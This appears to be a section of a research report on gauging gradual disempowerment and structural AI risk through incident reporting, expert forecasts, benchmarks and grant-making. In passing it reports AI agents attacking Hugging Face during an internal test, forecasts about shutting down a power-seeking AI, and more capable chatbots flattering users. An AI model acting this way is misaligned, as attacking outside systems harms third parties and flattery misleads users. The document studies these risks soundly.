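Incidents might become rarer even as people lose control. Suppose 40 officials in a benefits office decide all the cases and make 50 serious mistakes a year. Ten years later, an AI system decides nearly all the cases and makes five serious mistakes a year, and only two officials could still handle a case without it. Incidents have fallen by 90%, but if the system's owner changed the rules for claimants, hardly anyone in the office would be able to notice or object.

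Regulators could require organisations to report some of these slow changes as events. A hospital or ministry might have to report when it ended its last procedure for working without an AI system, or when a planned exercise showed that its staff could no longer take over from the system. Such reports would describe a loss of capacity before it harmed anyone.

### What mandatory reporting could add

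The public knows as much as it does about the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI chose to give investigators access. The technology newsletter Platformer points out that no rule required the company to publish that much detail. California's SB 53 requires large developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state but keeps those reports out of public records.

News stories also leave out the information investigators most need. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) notes that databases built on public information lack sensitive material such as an agent's reasoning and browsing history. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data. Unlike a volunteer database, a regulator could demand this access and protect trade secrets.

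The wording of a reporting rule would determine which incidents it covered. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) argues for reporting after deployment because pre-release audits can miss capabilities that appear later. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, so a rule limited to released products would have missed the best-documented case so far. To study structural causes, regulators would also need reports of near misses, of how many agents ran and for how many hours, and of any safety tests that a company shortened or skipped.

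The number of reported incidents would jump in the first year of such a rule. A developer that had disclosed four incidents voluntarily might report 40 under the new law, even if its systems were no more dangerous than before. Only figures from later years, reported under the same definitions, would indicate a trend.

Companies would also have reasons to hide incidents or to avoid looking for them. Wijk and colleagues admit that worry about discouraging developers from inviting investigators in future influenced some of their drafting decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. A legal duty would make access depend less on developers' goodwill. It would work better if the penalty for concealing an incident were much larger than the penalty for having one, since a regulator that punished every report would soon receive fewer of them.

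## Expert judgement and forecasts as a substitute for outcomes

Experts can weigh evidence that no incident database or statistic combines, such as a weakened safety pledge, a new law and an attack by a swarm of agents, and express the result as one probability. If the same people answered the same question every year, their answers would form a running estimate of the risk. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) similarly argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* for tracking how people's beliefs about risks change and which policies they expect to work. But such a series would measure beliefs, which can change while the risk stays the same.

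### Why the score arrives too late

Forecasters usually check their accuracy with the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability they gave and the result (1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) reports that prices on the prediction market Polymarket scored 0.116 on 293 questions about topics such as interest rates. Questions like these resolve soon enough to show who forecasts well.

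A question about extinction gives at most one result. In 2022, FRI ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast existential risks. According to a post co-written by Rose Hadshar, the experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the superforecasters, who have an excellent record on short-term questions, put it at 0.38%. If humanity survives, these forecasts will score 0.0009 and 0.00001, both close to the perfect score of 0, although the experts saw about eight times as much risk. Survival, like a run of safe years, would barely help to tell the two forecasts apart, and the scores would not be known until 78 years after the tournament.

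FRI's tournament partly avoided the wait for outcomes by using reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting other forecasters' answers. The organisers can calculate these scores immediately, but forecasters can agree with each other and still be wrong.

A related problem arose when FRI asked its regular panel of experts what share of the panel would describe AI progress as slow, moderate or rapid at the end of 2030. The average answer for "rapid" was 23%. FRI first presented this as the probability of rapid progress, but an expert could be certain that progress will be moderate and still expect 23% of the panel to call it rapid. FRI later changed the wording.

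### Conditional trees

Forecasters can also ask which events in the next few years would change their long-term estimate. For *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then named events that would raise or lower it. The team turned these events into 75 yes-or-no questions with precise conditions for each answer.

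Eight superforecasters judged each question in about a minute, and five people who knew the experts' views ranked the questions on the experts' behalf. The team then surveyed the superforecasters and 11 experts in more depth about a shortlist. Each expert answered only three or six of the questions.

A question is valuable if the answer is uncertain and would change the forecaster's mind. Its value of information is the amount of uncertainty that the answer should remove on average:

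VOI = H(p) − q H(p₁) − (1 − q) H(p₀)

Here *p* is the current estimate of the long-term risk, *q* is the chance of a yes, and *p₁* and *p₀* are the estimates after a yes and after a no. H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x) measures uncertainty in bits and is highest at 50%. The table gives each question's value as a share of the forecaster's initial uncertainty.

| Event | Superforecasters: risk multiplied by | Superforecasters: uncertainty removed | Experts: risk multiplied by | Experts: uncertainty removed |
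|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems restrict many people's money, votes, movement, internet access, housing or jobs (by 2030) | 13.4 | 3.55% | 1.9 | 1.26% |
| AI arms race with no dominant country or company (by 2030) | 1.0 | 0.26% | 1.1 | 0.37% |
| AI unintentionally kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (by 2050) | 23.2 | 6.34% | not asked | not asked |
| Developers have to shut down a power-seeking AI system (by 2050) | 2.4 | 1.59% | 1.4 | 3.00% |
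| Charity collapses, or corruption or autocracy rises sharply (by 2050) | 1.0 | 0.26% | 0.9 | 0.25% |
| Heavy AI investment with poor prospects for safety (by 2070) | 1.3 | 0.54% | 4.2 | 10.19% |
| No AI system that is both highly capable and aligned with human aims (by 2070) | 0.8 | 0.37% | 1.5 | 14.71% |

Both groups ranked the first event, which McCaslin and colleagues call an "administrative disempowerment warning shot", as the most informative question for 2030. Examples include AI systems keeping at least 5% of a country's voting-age citizens from taking part in a national election, or freezing the assets of at least 1% of its population for over a year.

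The experts' average estimate of extinction risk was 17%, and they gave this event a 37% chance. If it happened, the risk would rise to 0.17 × 1.9 ≈ 32%. By Bayes' rule, the event must then be more likely in worlds that end in extinction:

0.32 × 0.37 / 0.17 ≈ 70%

For the overall chance to be 37%, the event must have a probability of about 30% in the other worlds. If 2030 passes without it, the estimate becomes

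(0.30 × 0.17) / (0.30 × 0.17 + 0.70 × 0.83) ≈ 8%

Someone with exactly these views would therefore end the decade with a forecast of either 32% or 8%, a much larger change than a decade without a catastrophe could justify. Learning the answer to the question would remove about 10% of her uncertainty. The average reduction for the actual experts was only 1.26%, because McCaslin and colleagues calculated the value for each person before averaging.

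One person accounts for most of the superforecasters' high rating of the same question. This respondent gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their estimate of extinction a hundredfold if it happened, from 0.1% to 10%. The question would remove 25% of that person's uncertainty, but only about 0.5% on average for the other seven:

(8 × 3.55 − 25) / 7 ≈ 0.5%

The results for structural risk are more surprising, because neither an arms race nor failing institutions changed either group's estimate much. Participants may have thought that both would be about as common in safe worlds as in doomed ones. The long-term question also leaves out much of what structural risk covers. It requires the population to fall below 5,000 with AI as a proximate cause, so a future in which billions of people live without any influence would count as safe.

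On average, the shortlisted 2030 questions were nine times as informative as popular AI questions on forecasting websites (p = 0.025). But the first screening may have discarded better questions. McCaslin and colleagues included one randomly chosen 2030 question from the bottom half, about AI systems buying goods on their own, and the experts ranked it second.

A running estimate from such a small panel would also be unstable. The superforecasters' average estimate of extinction risk was 0.25% in July 2023 and 0.94% in a follow-up that began in February 2024. Two of the seven who answered the follow-up roughly quadrupled their estimates, and the other five did not change theirs. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the two may have been reacting to recent events or to thinking through scenarios.

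From 2030, researchers will be able to check whether forecasters change their minds as much as they expected to. Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024) lets the public follow four of the best questions, alongside the question about extinction, until 2100. However, each question will have only one answer, so nobody will see how forecasters would have reacted to the other answer.

Dai and colleagues faced the same limitation when they tested whether language models can propose informative questions, so they scored each model on its whole set of questions. For each of 293 market questions, a model proposed a smaller question that should resolve within 30 days. The researchers then measured how far the market price moved when the smaller question resolved. Even the best models only narrowly beat a baseline of price movements at random moments. Choosing good warning signs therefore seems hard even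 with quick feedback from prices, which is not available for extinction by 2100.

### Recent panels on competition, power and government

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covers structural risk more directly. In late 2025, its experts rated 24 risks over three rounds, seeing one another's reasons between rounds. They estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, both if governments and companies continued as before and if they made "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts to reduce AI risks.

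| Risk | No new measures | Pragmatic measures | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 7% | 58% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 11% | 39% |

These figures suggest that experts consider racing easier to reduce than concentration of power. But *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* warns that the description of the second scenario was deliberately brief, so experts may have imagined different policies. The figures therefore reflect optimism about policy in general, and a government can't use them to decide which law to pass.

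The definition of "catastrophe" was also broad. It included more than a million deaths, over $100 billion in financial losses, or civilisation-scale damage to something intangible, such as democratic norms. Treating the first two thresholds as equivalent implies a value of $100,000 per life. A panel worried about an expensive market crash could have given the same probability as a panel worried about war.

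MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* includes loss of human agency among its 24 risks and defines it partly as delegating key decisions to AI in ways that could disempower people. Its estimated chance of catastrophe, like that of the other risks, was still at least 5% with pragmatic measures. Five years may be too short for a process that Kulveit and colleagues expect to be gradual.

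Each month, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asks new questions of a panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. FRI's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's probability, in May and June 2026, that AI would cause a catastrophe killing over 10% of humanity within five years.

| Pace of AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
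| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The panel also forecast political conditions. The median expert gave about a 25% chance that, if progress is rapid, at least two of today's eight largest democratic economies would become authoritarian by 2040. Without that condition, the median expert expected the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. These forecasts can be checked against the Economist Intelligence Unit's published Democracy Index, although that index also relies on expert judgement.

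Experts gave a 50% chance that the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June, just after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count the suspension because the models were already public. Precise wording lets a forecast be scored, but it can exclude an event that many people would say matches the prediction.

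The panel's earlier survey, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), asked how AI would affect people's ability to solve problems and make difficult decisions. That question is closer to gradual disempowerment, but people's ability to make decisions can improve while they lose the power to make them.

The panel's record so far is a reason to adjust its estimates. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* acknowledges that recent benchmark results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating AI progress. The same experts think rapid progress is more dangerous, so they may also be underestimating the risk. A forecaster who accepts the figures for 2100 and gives rapid progress a 20% chance and slow progress an 80% chance would estimate the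 overall risk at 3.6%. If she raised the chance of rapid progress to 50%, her estimate would rise to 6%.

A median also leaves out the wide spread of opinion among experts. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) attributes about half of the variation in the experts' forecasts to disagreement between experts and about half to each expert's own uncertainty.

Small changes in wording can matter as much as the choice of expert. In 2023, Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. The researchers expected machines to be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every occupation only by 2116. An occupation is made up of tasks, so the dates should be close. If a panel switched from one wording to the other between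 surveys, the difference in answers could look like a large shift in opinion.

### Forecasting the effect of a policy

A panel could estimate the risk of catastrophe if a law passes and if it does not, but the difference between the two estimates does not give the effect of the law. Metaculus' *AI Risk and Policy Forecasts* describes an early, related exercise, a two-day workshop at which forecasters and subject experts evaluated ways to reduce AI risk.

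Suppose the world is equally likely to be calm or alarming, and a law would halve the risk in either case.

| | Calm world | Alarming world |
|---|---|---|
| Risk without the law | 1% | 6% |
| Risk with the law | 0.5% | 3% |
| Chance that the law passes | 10% | 80% |

The law passes mostly in the alarming world, so its passage is evidence that we are in that world. An accurate forecaster would put the risk at about 2.7% if the law passes and 1.9% if it fails, which makes the law look harmful even though it halves the risk.

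McCaslin and colleagues did not require the links in their trees to be causal, so preventing a warning sign would not necessarily reduce the risk. To estimate a policy's effect, researchers would have to ask forecasters to compare two worlds that are identical until the vote, one where the policy passes and one where it fails. A forecast of the difference can never be checked, because only one of those worlds will exist.

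### The Doomsday Clock

The Doomsday Clock is the best-known index of expert judgement about catastrophe, but it does not give a probability. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, founded in 1945, created the Clock in 1947, with midnight representing catastrophe. The Bulletin's Science and Security Board sets it every year in consultation with a Board of Sponsors that includes eight Nobel laureates (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026).

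In January 2026, the board moved the Clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest it has ever been. UChicago News' *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) lists expiring nuclear treaties, climate change, and AI and disinformation among the reasons. The board blamed a "failure of leadership" in a passage quoted by the Japanese science agency JST.

The Doomsday Clock has no published formula for converting events into time, so although anyone can check whether a treaty expired, nobody can check whether its expiry was worth four seconds. A second also doesn't stand for a fixed amount of risk. In 1991, after the Cold War, the Clock stood at 17 minutes to midnight, 12 times as far away as it is now, but this doesn't mean the board thinks the danger has grown twelvefold. The Clock also combines nuclear war, climate change, biology and AI in one reading, so a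 rise in another risk could hide a fall in the risk from AI.

Annual judgements can miss short periods of extreme danger. The Doomsday Clock stood at seven minutes to midnight throughout the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, and its next change, in 1963, moved it back to 12 minutes after a treaty to limit nuclear tests. The Clock may therefore be better understood as a judgement of whether leaders are taking the right steps, which is the basis UChicago News gives for moving the hands.

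People have mainly used the Clock to get attention and demand action. PBS's *'Doomsday Clock' ticks closer to midnight amid threats from AI* (2026) calls the Bulletin a "science-oriented advocacy group". When the board set the Clock in 2026, it called for limits on nuclear arsenals, international guidelines on AI and agreements on biological threats, according to Nukewatch's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026). People who want action have a reason to hesitate before moving the hands back, though the board's judgement may still be right.

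### Selection and shared mistakes

The experts who study AI catastrophe most closely often chose the subject because it worried them. McCaslin and colleagues recruited their experts through their own funders and contacts, and 13 of the 21 put the probability of extinction above 10%. The superforecasters in the main survey were all sceptics, and remained so after a long structured debate with worried experts.

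The composition of a panel can therefore affect its average forecast more than anything that happens in the world. Eleven experts who average 16.8% and eight superforecasters who average 0.25% have a joint average of 9.8%. Replacing three of the experts with superforecasters would lower it to 7.2%, which would look like a fall of more than a quarter in the risk.

Larger panels do not solve the problem if their members make the same mistakes. If *n* experts are equally reliable and any two experts' errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as accurate as that of

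n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. For 272 experts and a correlation of 0.3, this is about 3.3. Even a correlation of 0.1 leaves fewer than ten. Experts who read the same papers and talk to the same colleagues could easily have errors this similar. The 95% confidence interval for competitive dynamics in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, 12.0% to 21.6%, reflects variation among the people who answered, and would not reveal an assumption they all got wrong.

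A panel could reduce these problems by keeping the same members and question wording for several years and publishing each member's answers and reasons. If members also answered questions that resolve within a year, such as whether a named company will release a model before outside tests finish, readers could give more weight to the members with better records. This weighting would still assume that people who are good at predicting next year's releases are also good at predicting a catastrophe decades away, which nobody can test before the forecasts are needed.

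## How researchers judge work that has no benchmark

Researchers also depend on judgement when they choose projects, which they must do long before anyone knows whether the risk has fallen. In much of AI research, they can soon test an idea on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, but most work on gradual disempowerment has nothing comparable.

### How research taste forms

Research taste is the judgement researchers use to pick problems and recognise good work before results are in. *My Research Process* (Nanda, 2025) uses the term broadly, to cover choosing problems, deciding which odd results are worth pursuing, and judging which experiments will convince people. Nanda, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that talent matters but taste is largely learned.

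Some research skills are easier to learn because feedback comes quickly. A programmer finds out within minutes whether a fix worked, while someone learning when to abandon a project may wait weeks for feedback, and someone learning to generate good ideas may wait months. *A model of research skill*, a post based on interviews with successful researchers, suggests that feedback is worse in research than in programming or start-ups.

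Suppose one researcher wants a chatbot to stop agreeing with users' false claims. She tries five changes a week and measures the effect of each on 1,000 test conversations. A second researcher proposes an independent office whose approval any ministry would need before handing a class of decisions to AI. Founding the office and running it long enough to judge it might take five years.

If each researcher's hunches are right 60% of the time, it takes about 150 results to have an 80% chance of showing that the hunches beat a coin toss (at the 5% significance level). The first researcher would have that many results in 30 weeks, the second in 750 years. Someone would also have to decide whether each office had preserved human control, and there is no agreed way to measure that.

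In the meantime, the second researcher gets feedback from colleagues, editors and officials. They can see whether her proposal is clear, original and legal, so her taste will get better at predicting what they approve of. That helps if they know what works, but she will probably also learn any mistake they share.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar danger in plans to have AI agents do safety research. It defines "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks" as those that lack clear evaluation criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Errors in such work can go undetected even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. One of the paper's examples is steering a body of research and dividing resources among its directions, which people now do with the same flawed judgement.

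Some parts of the second researcher's proposal are easier to check than others. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025), distinguishes conceptual research from normal science and from tasks that improve a number. He thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science, but that just thinking about a conceptual argument is a comparatively weak way to evaluate it. A trial in a dozen town councils could begin to show within a year whether ministries would obey the new office, which is a question for normal social science. The trial would not settle whether the office would protect the kind of control that matters, because that is a conceptual question.

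### Douglas's list of projects

Raymond Douglas, a co-author of the original paper on gradual disempowerment, proposed follow-up work in *Gradual Disempowerment: Concrete Research Projects* (2025). His topics include how gradual disempowerment interacts with other AI risks, why property rights are stable, and how ideas spread through simulated societies of AI agents. He expected that a smart, motivated undergraduate could make useful progress on many of them in 10 to 20 hours. He promised to comment on the first ten one-page plans he received, and later noted that seven had arrived.

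Kulveit and colleagues had already proposed particular indicators. Douglas asks the questions that someone would have to answer to make a working system out of them:

- Which features of the world are relevant indicators?
- How can researchers measure or approximate them, in theory and in practice?
- How can they forecast the indicators' future values?
- How can they build a representative portfolio, including a way to allow for things that are important but hard to measure?
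- How should they adapt the indicators to different audiences, such as governments that may themselves have an incentive to reduce human influence?
- How can people act on the results without falling foul of Goodhart's law?

Choosing a portfolio of measures is hard because the ten easiest series to collect would mostly be economic statistics. Their average could stay steady while people's influence over culture or the courts collapsed. Leaving an area out of the average because it is hard to measure gives it a weight of zero, which is almost certainly wrong.

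The last question matters to Douglas because he expects regulation to depend on the answer. He thinks red tape against gradual disempowerment is basically doomed in the long term but crucial in the short term. He also thinks it requires barriers that are useful, feasible and easy for officials to recognise.

Douglas called this the project he most wished he could do, but admitted that he was not working on it. He was mainly trying to describe good futures, and also working on ways for AI to help people bargain, settle disputes and make collective decisions. He may have been right to put those first, but he had no score for comparing the options, so he relied on his taste.

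### A critic who could not follow the threat

Another proposal on the list was AI that works with people instead of replacing them. One commenter could not see why that would help. They argued that if full automation arrives soon anyway, making people more productive beforehand gains only a short delay, and that the most effective way to do it may be to build more capable AI, which also speeds up automation. They added that they could not come up with a model of gradual disempowerment that made sense to them and matched the paper's claims, but that they might be missing something.

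Douglas agreed with the critic that helping people work with AI makes the problem worse in some ways, but he guessed that a solution would require it and promised to explain why in a later piece. He also said the critic might be right about whether it would slow the development of fully autonomous AI. He attributed the remaining disagreement to assumptions that would be hard to untangle in a comment thread, including how easily people can still influence what form advanced AI eventually takes.

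Both were well informed and argued in good faith, but neither named an observation that would have changed their mind. Evidence could have helped resolve some of the dispute. For example, they could have asked whether companies that sell AI assistants for human workers later spend less on replacing those workers than similar companies do.

Confusion about what gradual disempowerment means makes indicators harder to validate, because researchers who picture different threats will disagree about whether an indicator tracks the right one. But one reader's confusion does not show that the concept is incoherent. Researchers could find out how common this confusion is by giving 20 readers of the original paper the same 30 short scenarios and asking which count as gradual disempowerment. The scenarios readers disagree on would show where the definition needs work.

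### Where to start

Indicators are a good place to begin because trying to measure something can reveal what is unclear about it. People built usable thermometers long before physicists could explain temperature, and disagreements between thermometers helped them improve both the instruments and their understanding of temperature. Douglas likewise thinks the more ideas for indicators, the better. But thermometer makers could check their work against melting ice and boiling water, and researchers know of no such fixed points for human influence.

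Others would clarify the goal first, since an indicator is hard to interpret unless we know which direction is good. If an AI adviser talks a voter out of a choice she would have regretted, whether her influence rose or fell depends on how much paternalism a good future allows. Douglas wants descriptions of futures that are coherent, feasible and positive, and expects a trade-off between the last two. He also asks what the world would have to look like in two or three years for people to feel that things were going well. That question is especially useful for measurement because its answer has a date attached, and without dates, work on concepts can continue for years with no sign of whether it is succeeding.

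Some researchers prefer to work on problems that already provide feedback. Simulations of many AI agents, for instance, can produce results within days. One hope is that AI systems could do the easily checked research first and then help with the rest. A reader of a related post by Ryan Greenblatt doubted this, because AI that is good at raising metrics may not do "non-fake work" on questions about society.

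In *The best approaches for mitigating "the intelligence curse" (or gradual disempowerment)*, Greenblatt (2025) explains why he works on something else. He doubts that these threats would disempower all humans, although he thinks power could become concentrated in a small group, and he considers misaligned AI a likelier route to the worst outcomes. He does not cite lack of feedback as a reason. He thinks people who do worry about gradual disempowerment should favour requiring companies to let outsiders customise their models, giving everyone an AI representative loyal to them, and raising public awareness. In his view, aligned AI advisers could take on the harder research about whole civilisations later. He wrote the post in about an hour and a half and warned that it might be poorly argued.

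The lack of feedback could still be a reason to leave the field, but it is an equally good reason to stay and work out which proposals would help. If one proposal in ten would help and nobody can tell which, a government that adopts one has a 10% chance of choosing one that helps, however many proposals researchers write. A test that raised this chance to 20% would do as much good as doubling the share of proposals that would help.

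A commenter who co-wrote *The Intelligence Curse*, an essay series about people losing power once their labour has no value, objected to Greenblatt's focus on clear routes to disaster. The commenter argued that people should also protect the conditions that have kept life improving, even when the benefit is vague, and said people were right to resist communism in the 1950s, before economists agreed that markets would make people richer. This is a fair warning against demanding proof too early, but the commenter chose the example with hindsight, and people with equally vague convictions have also backed causes that did harm.

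Indicators and concepts depend on each other, so it seems sensible to develop them together in short rounds. A team could propose one indicator, apply it to ten organisations, and revise the concept wherever the result conflicts with what people who work there report.

### Why a benchmark is not enough

A benchmark can also mislead. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked in *Safetywashing* whether safety benchmarks measure anything beyond a model's capabilities. They worried that developers could present ordinary capability improvements as progress on safety.

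Ren and colleagues first combined 12 capability benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics and common sense, into one score. They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of results on which the models differ most. For the 26 chat models, this score captured about 71% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. They then calculated the rank correlation between this score and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher always meant safer.

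| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions on long texts, used in research on supervising advanced AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 0.33 |
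| Human Jailbreaks | Resisting prompts written to bypass safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge that could help make biological weapons | −0.88 |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.675 with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks were closely correlated with general capability and the computing power used in training. A larger model would probably score better on these even if nobody had worked on safety. But more capable models flattered users more, so the researcher who wants to stop her chatbot from agreeing with false claims would be working against the trend.

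The scoring rule alone can create the problem. The Brier score, which forecasters also use, is the sum of two parts:

Brier score = calibration error + refinement

The Brier score is the sum of calibration error and refinement, and lower is better. Calibration error is the squared gap between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Refinement depends on how well the model can separate right answers from wrong ones, and it shrinks as accuracy rises. A model that is right 60% of the time, with a stated confidence of always 60%, is perfectly calibrated and scores 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A model that is right 90% of the time with a stated confidence of 99% is overconfident but gets a better score, 0.0081 + 0.09 ≈ 0.098. Across chat models, the correlation with accuracy was 0.955 for the Brier score but only 0.20 for a measure of calibration error alone.

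A high correlation does not make the property unimportant. Ren and colleagues argue that safety researchers should concentrate on problems that will remain even as models become more capable. They also accept that a low correlation does not show that a benchmark is good. A benchmark that scored models by coin toss would have a correlation near zero.

They use these results to criticize research that relies on long verbal arguments. For example, similar arguments for studying resistance to attack applied to two kinds of benchmark, but only one kind closely followed capability. This is good evidence that intuition predicts correlations poorly. It is much weaker evidence about gradual disempowerment, because their method needs an existing benchmark and dozens of models to compare, and there is only one world economy. They left out safety areas without well-established benchmarks.

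The same check would be useful for experiments on cooperation. In the simulated fishery, for example, a developer could improve only a model's arithmetic and announce progress on cooperation.

In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and analysed the 48 that gave usable rankings. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusing harmful requests, often ranked the models differently, with some correlations near or below zero. In one comparison, a benchmark's scoring method predicted agreement between rankings about twice as well as the concept it was meant to measure (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

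One example from Desai and colleagues is BBQ, a test of social bias. A typical question says that Maria and John often go to the gym and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might answer "John", but so might a model that reasons badly, and accuracy on BBQ followed reasoning benchmarks more closely than other tests of bias. They note that BBQ is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model. They also caution that safety benchmarks may agree weakly because the concepts they measure have several sides, in which case each benchmark could be sound.

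Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, audited four tests of AI agents. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of agents' behaviour as safe or unsafe, and 52.7% of the records are unsafe. The main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that the model catches with the share of its warnings that are correct. A program that always answers "unsafe" would score

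2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) ≈ 0.69

which beats five of the 21 real models, all of which could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

The audit also shows how easily a small sample can mislead. With seven models, correctly recognising safe records on R-Judge appeared to trade off against refusing harmful tasks on another test (a correlation of −0.64). With 18 models the correlation was 0.02, and a quarter of random sets of seven gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Many benchmark papers would not have caught such an error. According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a review of 445 articles on benchmarks found that only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

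### Partial substitutes

Researchers without a benchmark can still make it harder to fool themselves, most simply by writing down their predictions before seeing the results. Fernández Domingos and Han did this for their racing experiment, so readers can distinguish its tests of those predictions from its exploratory findings.

Informal notes help less. Wang, Han and colleagues wrote down their hypotheses before each stage but had no independent timestamps, and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results. After one correlation fell below their planned stopping point, they drew up a new protocol with more models and an updated prediction. They disclose all this and call the whole analysis exploratory. Their notes let readers see how the plan changed but did not prevent the changes.

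The researcher who proposed the independent office could predict, for example, that in the first year of its trial, town councils will submit 40 plans and the office will change or reject at least six. If the office approved all 40, submitting a few deliberately bad plans would help show whether it was too weak.

Adversarial review, in which critics try to refute an argument, already happens in public comments. One reader of Greenblatt's post objected that AI representatives would help ordinary people only once the systems were so good that the user's skill no longer mattered, and that most people would have lost their influence by then. Another asked what would happen if a government ran tens of thousands of stronger systems against each citizen's weaker one. These are serious objections, but Greenblatt had decided in advance not to engage with the comments, to save time. Whoever commissions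 such work could pay for a reply to the objections.

Douglas suggests a more organised version. He lists common objections to gradual disempowerment and asks someone to find the best form of each and the extra assumptions it needs. One objection is that prosperity will grow faster than people's share of it shrinks. If workers' share of output fell from 60% to 6% while output grew twentyfold, their total pay would still double. The objection therefore works only if influence depends on how much people have rather than how much they have compared with everyone else, and researchers could look for evidence on which it is.

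Critics do not always reach agreement, as the debate between superforecasters and worried experts showed. Adversarial review has worked better where critics could reanalyse the data, as they did for the study of Los Angeles restaurant grades, although their paper came out 16 years after the original.

Researchers can also check their work against historical cases, whose outcomes are known. Douglas proposes studying several cases, including Japan before and after the Meiji Restoration of 1868, the East India Company's rule in India, the largely bloodless decline of the British aristocracy, and Norway. Norway is a useful test of the claim that governments neglect citizens whose taxes they do not need, because it became rich from oil and remained a democracy. If that is because it had strong institutions before it found oil, the lesson for AI might be to strengthen institutions early. Researchers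 should choose cases before looking into how they turned out, since it is easy to find a few that fit almost any theory. Historical comparisons are also limited because the group gaining power has always been human.

Finally, supporters and critics could agree in advance on what counts as failure. They might decide, for example, that an indicator fails if it cannot distinguish ten offices that recently managed a week without their AI systems from ten that could not. An answer to Douglas's question about the next two or three years could include this kind of commitment, but nobody appears to have published an agreed failure condition for work on gradual disempowerment.

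## How funders judge grants and the growth of the field

Like researchers, funders rely on research taste to choose between proposals, but they also have to decide which grants to renew and explain their choices to donors. Funders of AI governance and cooperative AI have published more about how they choose grants than about what the grants achieved.

### What funders ask applicants

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplies so much of the philanthropic money for AI safety that it hopes other donors will correct its blind spots. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, lists the applicant's theory of change, track record, strategic judgement, awareness of what could go wrong, and cost-effectiveness among its main criteria. A theory of change is a results chain that the applicant draws up in advance, showing how the planned work would make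 a catastrophe less likely or less severe.

Coefficient's first grants usually run for one or two years, at $200,000 to $2 million a year. It considers renewal once it has more evidence of success, but it did not specify what that evidence would be. A think tank could cite briefings it gave or a clause it got into a law, which are very different kinds of success. Coefficient's examples of catastrophe were misuse and loss of control over autonomous systems, but someone working on gradual disempowerment could still have applied under a heading such as threat modelling or international governance.

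The Cooperative AI Foundation, which funds research on cooperation involving AI systems, judges proposals on five central criteria, including impact, feasibility and neglectedness. To judge neglectedness, it has to estimate before a project starts how likely it is that very similar work would happen soon without its money. Anyone proposing a benchmark must also explain why AI progress won't quickly push scores to the maximum.

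The foundation's record of past grants mostly describes outputs. For example, the foundation reports that a $134,175 grant for a contest between cooperative AI agents attracted 672 submissions from 117 teams. These figures show that many people took part, at about $200 per submission, but not that AI systems outside the contest cooperate any better.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund plans to give $20 million to $40 million, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Its advisers estimate how much good each additional dollar would do at each organisation, and the fund uses these estimates to divide the money. This shows where advisers disagree, but it does not test whether any of them is right.

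The UK AI Security Institute has funded work closer to structural risk. Its Systemic Safety Grants, launched in 2024, offered up to £200,000 for research on the systems and infrastructure in which people use AI. A grant of this size can show whether a research method is workable, but its effect on a whole society's resilience would be hard to detect.

### Checkpoints with probabilities

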